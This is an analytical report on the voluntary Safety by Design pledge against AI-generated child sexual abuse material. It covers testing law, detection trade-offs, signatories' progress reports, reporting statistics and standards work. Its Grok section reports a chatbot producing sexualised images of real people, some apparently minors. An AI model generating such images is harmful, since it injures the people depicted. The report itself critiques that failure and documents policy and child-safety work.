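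As of September 2025, US federal law did not protect companies or researchers who tested models for AIG-CSAM. Arkansas had made an exception for such testing, but a state exception is no defence to a federal charge. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who co-wrote a report on the subject that July, proposed that Congress pass a narrow safe harbour. The Department of Justice could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the letter. The main danger of any exemption is that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggested limiting it to a company's employees and contractors, which would exclude impostors but also independent researchers working without a company's permission.

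There was no sign of a federal safe harbour by August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's selective list of bills, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. Another bill would have NIST issue voluntary guidance on removing known CSAM from training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*.

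The UK government has gone further, with amendments that allowed ministers to create, by regulations, a legal defence for testers they authorise. The defence can also cover tests for grooming advice, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from testing or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they could not tell when safeguards failed. The government told the House of Lords that public safety organisations faced the same risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

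The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. Under the Act, a tester is protected only once ministers have made the regulations and granted permission. A briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), noted that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not ordinary developers. Hosts are exempt under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* if they did not know what a user had uploaded and remove it promptly once they find out. Refusing Category 2c models would therefore become a legal matter for UK hosts as well as a recommendation, but these sections had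 not come into force by the end of June.

### Costs and side effects

Thorn and its co-authors accept that developers who clean a dataset too aggressively may make the model worse at unrelated tasks. They suggest greater transparency about datasets and a general technique called bootstrapped learning as remedies, but give no figures for how much ability a model would lose or how much of it these remedies would recover.

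Automated detection can also be biased. A classifier might find abuse of light-skinned children more reliably than abuse of dark-skinned children. The paper recommends that companies measure accuracy for each group instead of relying on an average. Companies also have to understand cultural differences in what counts as abusive or sexual. The paper acknowledges that its resources and its view of regulation lean towards the Global North.

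Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of the 10 million images on a service are abusive, and a classifier catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. It would flag about 10,000 harmless images, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. This is why the paper recommends human review of decisions and an appeals process for users.

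Human review, however, exposes more people to the material. Moderators and red teamers can suffer long-term trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. The paper recommends that companies provide training and organised psychological support, and check that outside contractors do too. It also suggests a shared library of cleaned datasets, so that people review the same images only once. This would reduce the harm more directly than counselling, but the paper lists it as a future opportunity and not among the 23 mitigations.

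The paper does not list privacy among its trade-offs, although several of its measures involve inspecting what people type and upload. It suggests identity checks only as an option for closed services. It treats search as low risk and image generation and uploads as high risk, and lists possible checks ranging from an email address to an identity document. Stronger checks would help police trace offenders but would also require many innocent users to hand over personal data, and the paper does not weigh this benefit against the loss of privacy.

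In November 2026 Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, announced new rules in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reported that large platforms will have to detect even previously unseen CSAM, but only in content that users share publicly. Ofcom conceded that its separate guidance on judging encrypted groups by signs such as their profile pictures may interfere significantly with privacy. The rules need Parliament's approval and would take effect in February 2027.

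### When the weights are public

Many of these safeguards depend on control over the running model. A developer loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. It can no longer check requests, filter output or ban a user, and it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a hosting site later removes the model, it becomes harder to find, but those copies still work.

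Most of the measures that still work are taken before release, such as cleaning the data, testing the model and building in a watermark. They can make abuse harder and accidental output rarer, which is roughly what Thorn and its co-authors claim for them. They cannot guarantee stopping a determined person, especially if Redmiles's early results hold up. Hosted generation offers much stronger protection because it keeps the weights private, but it gives up most of what makes a model open. For a model in Category 2a or 2b that nobody can fix, that seems a reasonable trade-off, since a mistaken release cannot be reversed.

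After publication, other parties have to act. Search engines can delist abusive services, and social platforms can remove the images. The paper also suggests that developers build protections into the software people use to run and modify models, though again only as a future opportunity. It leaves out app stores, domain registrars and companies that rent out computing power, on the grounds that AI companies and platforms could do the most at the time.

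## What the companies reported and what followed, 2024 to 2026

When the companies signed, they agreed to publish their progress, and Thorn let each choose how. A company could fill in a survey about its measures and their results, point to an existing transparency report, or do both. Companies that filled in the survey could choose whether to let Thorn list what they had promised but "not yet implemented". Thorn published the answers with a warning that it had not investigated or audited any of them.

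### Three quarterly reports

Only the small companies reported every quarter. Civitai and Metaphysic started in July 2024, and Invoke joined them in October. In the first report, Portnoff found that Civitai had not started on two principles and Metaphysic had not started on one. Three months later, neither had made any further progress. Civitai cited other priorities, and Metaphysic was raising money.

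By January 2025, Civitai had begun checking the images produced by models on its servers, and Invoke had built its own system for monitoring users' prompts. Metaphysic again had nothing new to report. These results are modest, but the short interval between reports made delays easier to see than they are in an annual report.

### The first annual report

The report of October 2025 covers April 2024 to April 2025 and was the first to include the eight larger signatories.

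| Company | What it provided | Main figures in Thorn's report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Link to its own report | None |
| Anthropic | Survey and link | 859 uploads of CSAM detected and reported |
| Google | Survey and link | Over 19,000 test prompts and 700,000 responses evaluated; over 600 uploads reported in 2024 |
| Meta, OpenAI | Survey | No counts of abuse detected |
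| Civitai | Survey and gap analysis | 338,292 violating prompts; 191 AI-generated items found in output and reported |
| Invoke | Survey and gap analysis | 3,302 violating prompts, all reported |
| Metaphysic | Survey and gap analysis | No CSAM found |
| Mistral AI | Survey and gap analysis | No CSAM found in uploads; no count of violating prompts |

Civitai gave the most data. It removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce abusive material, then fixed and restored 15 of them. It also banned 21,842 accounts. Its in-house detectors for generated images are only 75 to 80% accurate, and staff mainly review what the detectors flag, so the 191 items are a minimum. The largest gap was that Civitai did not test whether new models could produce abusive material before hosting them, and relied heavily on users to report bad ones. It told Thorn that it lacked the hardware to test models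 at scale and hoped to launch a trial system later in 2025. Thorn had pointed out this gap in July 2024, along with Civitai's failure to check images against verified lists of known CSAM, which Civitai had also not fixed.

Invoke checked prompts but not the images that users uploaded or its service generated. It said it had found no case of its monitoring missing an abusive prompt, but without checking the output it had little chance of finding one. It collected no data from the open-source version of its software. Metaphysic's reported figure of zero is easier to believe, because film studios supply its data, staff review every item and nobody outside the company can use its models. However, the company had run only two trial red teaming exercises.

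Mistral AI said it had audited all its training datasets. Thorn added that this claim referred to a filter for nudity in general. Mistral also relied on an outside supplier for image generation and had not confirmed what that supplier did to prevent abuse.

Anthropic said it had tested all its models for child safety risks, but a year after signing the principles, it was still setting up hash matching for its training data. Google did not say how many of the 700,000 responses it tested broke its rules, so the number measures how much it tested, not how safe its models were. Meta filtered its training data except where humans had reviewed a whole dataset or the source platform appeared to have standard safeguards. It judged the platforms partly by their own public statements. OpenAI described several layers of detection and said a person reviews every flagged image and video.

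The companies that provided only links may have done as much as the others, but readers have to make the comparison themselves. Stability AI, for example, covered the same twelve months in its own report on its image, video, 3D and audio models.

The choice of format also favoured companies that said less. Thorn noted that Mistral's model cards lacked a child safety section. For the same principle, OpenAI said only that it encouraged developer ownership by working closely with its product team, and Thorn did not comment because OpenAI's entry had no gap analysis. A reader comparing the two entries might conclude that Mistral was further behind, when it may only have allowed more scrutiny.

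There is no sign of a second annual report. Thorn's progress page did not list one in August 2026, and its *2026 mid-year update* (2026) did not mention one. The first report came out six months after the period it covered, so on the same schedule the second would be due in October 2026.

### What the counts measure

A count of detected abuse depends on how many people use a service, how hard the company looks and what it decides to report. Invoke sent NCMEC a report for every violating prompt. Civitai reported generated images only after a reviewer confirmed they were AIG-CSAM, or about one report for every 1,800 violating prompts. Invoke therefore filed 17 times as many of these reports as Civitai, from a hundredth as many violating prompts. These ratios don't show which service was safer, because Civitai's filters may have stopped nearly all the attempts, or its detectors may have missed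 many of the results.

An auditor would also ask about some of Civitai's figures. In October 2024 the company said it had prevented over 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AIG-CSAM, but the annual report gave a total of 380 since it joined. Civitai also counted 1,691,460 warnings shown to users, exactly five times its number of violating prompts. It explained that warnings appear earlier in the process than confirmed violations, but the exact multiple suggests that the number of warnings was calculated rather than counted.

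Thorn's summary of the year relies heavily on such numbers. Thorn wrote that companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models and shown millions of warnings. Civitai accounts for nearly all of these in the figures printed in the annual report. Thorn concluded that Safety by Design is effective when companies implement it rigorously. That may be true, but the reports contain no baseline from before the pledge and no comparison with companies that never signed.

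### Thorn's lessons and its double role

Thorn explains what went wrong more convincingly than what worked. Its first lesson is that general filters for adult content miss CSAM, which can be poorly produced, deliberately obscured or free of nudity. Mistral's audit is an example. Removing CSAM is also not enough when a model can combine concepts, and Thorn wants more companies to address this for every type of data, including text.

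All four companies that accepted a gap analysis, or their suppliers, relied on metadata for provenance and had not adapted it to deliberate misuse. Thorn found that almost no open-source releases used provenance. It wrote that developers of open models should apply the safeguards they use for closed ones, such as cleaning training data and documenting their tests. It also wrote that model hosts and search engines were missing chances to prevent access to harmful tools.

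AI agents and models that write code were not yet a focus in 2024. Thorn saw no meaningful measures to stop people from using them to automate sexual extortion or to build services that create sexualised images of children. Agents have become much more capable since then, so this gap has probably grown more serious.

Thorn's advice to use specialised detection tools also benefits its business. OpenAI uses Thorn's classifier and its Safer product to check uploads and output. Mistral used Safer's hash matching but later stopped. Invoke blocks models on a list that Thorn maintains. In a 2026 brochure for AI companies, Thorn cites its role in convening the signatories as a reason to work with it.

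There is no evidence that Thorn found gaps because its own products fill them, or that it went easy on a customer, though a reviewer in its position could be tempted to do either. Its technical argument for specialised tools is sound, and OpenAI's gap analysis is missing because of an option that every signatory had. But Thorn did not verify anything, so readers must rely on its judgement and cannot easily tell whether its commercial interests affected it. An auditor with no products to sell would be better placed to do this work.

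### What the outside figures count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The increase is not a reliable measure of growth in AI-generated abuse, because 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on.

In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed about 380,000 of nearly half a million AI-related reports. NCMEC described the increase as alarming but did not explain what Amazon had found. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon had detected the material in data it gathered to improve its models. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that none of the 380,000 reports concerned AI-generated images; they concerned apparent matches with known CSAM of real victims.

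Amazon has since stated that it detected 1,098,047 possible matches, and that human review found 99.6% of them to be false positives and confirmed only 4,376. Amazon had scanned billions of items, so an error rate of less than one in a thousand was enough to produce this many false positives.

Amazon, a signatory, scanned its data and removed suspect files before training, as the principles ask. But it reported the files before a person had checked them, and it could not say where they came from. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports actionable. NCMEC's system was already overloaded, which was one of the problems the principles were meant to ease, and Amazon's reports added to it.

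Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, roughly six times the 2024 total. The category is broad and, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, includes AI-generated images as well as chats and other activity in which AI played some part. Over 12,000 of the reports concerned CSAM in training data, and over 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds that year.

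The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that works to remove CSAM from the internet, has also seen an increase, but its published figures are hard to reconcile. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says IWF reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, before the year was over. Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI’s Child Safety Blueprint targets AI-linked risks to minors*, puts the IWF's figure at over 8,000 cases in the first half of 2025, up 14%. The two sources presumably use different units, since one report can contain many images, and their figures show very different rates of growth.

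None of these trends can show whether the pledge worked, because reports would rise if abuse became more common or if signatories looked harder for it.

### Grok

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, never signed the principles. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and some of the people shown appeared to be minors. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January, and xAI restricted the feature.

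xAI ran Grok on servers it controlled, so the difficulties of open models do not explain this failure. The company could have tested the feature before release, refused the requests and checked the images before anyone saw them, all of which the 2024 paper recommends. The case is strong evidence that a voluntary pledge does not protect children from companies that do not sign it. It is weaker evidence that signing would have helped, because nobody has independently checked whether the signatories' safeguards work.

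### From a pledge to standards and law

The closest successor to the pledge is a recommended practice at IEEE, an engineering association whose standards include Wi-Fi. IEEE approved the project in March 2024, a month before the companies announced their commitments. Like the 2024 paper, the recommended practice covers the development, deployment and maintenance of open and closed models. Thorn led the effort to set up the working group. Its chair, Michael Simpson, is presumably the same person who co-wrote Thorn's annual report.

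In September 2025 the group voted to send its draft to ballot, the formal vote that precedes approval. A year later the draft was still not an approved standard. It was missing from IEEE's December 2025 approvals (IEEE, 2025) and from those published up to 17 September 2026 (IEEE, 2026). Ballots can take several rounds, so the delay does not mean the draft has failed. Even after approval, a recommended practice would not bind anyone unless a law or contract required it. It would still give outside auditors an agreed text to check companies against, which the pledge did not.

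Thorn also contributed to NIST AI 100-4, a US government document on reducing the risks of synthetic content. Thorn and All Tech Is Human had submitted a joint comment to NIST. The document is voluntary guidance for companies, though Thorn calls it a standard.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Signing it is voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Thorn says its input helped secure a requirement that developers document how they remove CSAM from training data, and helped get CSAM treated as a systemic risk.

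Mistral's answers suggest that a law can matter much more to a company than a pledge. Mistral told Thorn that it was waiting for the final details of the AI Act before adding a child safety section to its model cards, settling its approach to provenance and establishing a full red teaming process. It had promised in April 2024 to work on all three. The law gave Mistral a reason to do this work, but its unsettled details also led the company to delay.

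In the UK, Thorn (2025) wrote a safety protocol with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. The institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes it as practical steps for developers, model hosts and others. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the government was asked whether it would make the recommendations mandatory for all AI developers. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to existing bans on CSAM, the duty of online services to find and remove it, and further legislation.

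Signatories have also begun to ask for changes in the law. In April 2026 OpenAI published a Child Safety Blueprint for the US. According to Gülen, it calls for legal reform, faster reporting to law enforcement and stronger safeguards in AI systems. A company that supports such laws may still lobby over the details, but its support makes it harder for others to argue that regulation is unworkable.

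### All Tech Is Human's part since the launch

Thorn now appears to do the work largely alone. All Tech Is Human joined it in recommending quarterly reports, but Thorn ran the surveys, and two people from Thorn wrote the annual report. When Thorn announced the UK protocol in December 2025, it mentioned All Tech Is Human only as its partner in the original launch. Thorn also describes the IEEE project and the EU code as its own work.

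Neither organisation has announced an end to the partnership. All Tech Is Human still draws attention to the subject, but there is little sign that it helps to check whether the companies keep their promises. A convener may reasonably step back once the work becomes technical, but its withdrawal left the review to an organisation that sells products to some of the companies it reviews.
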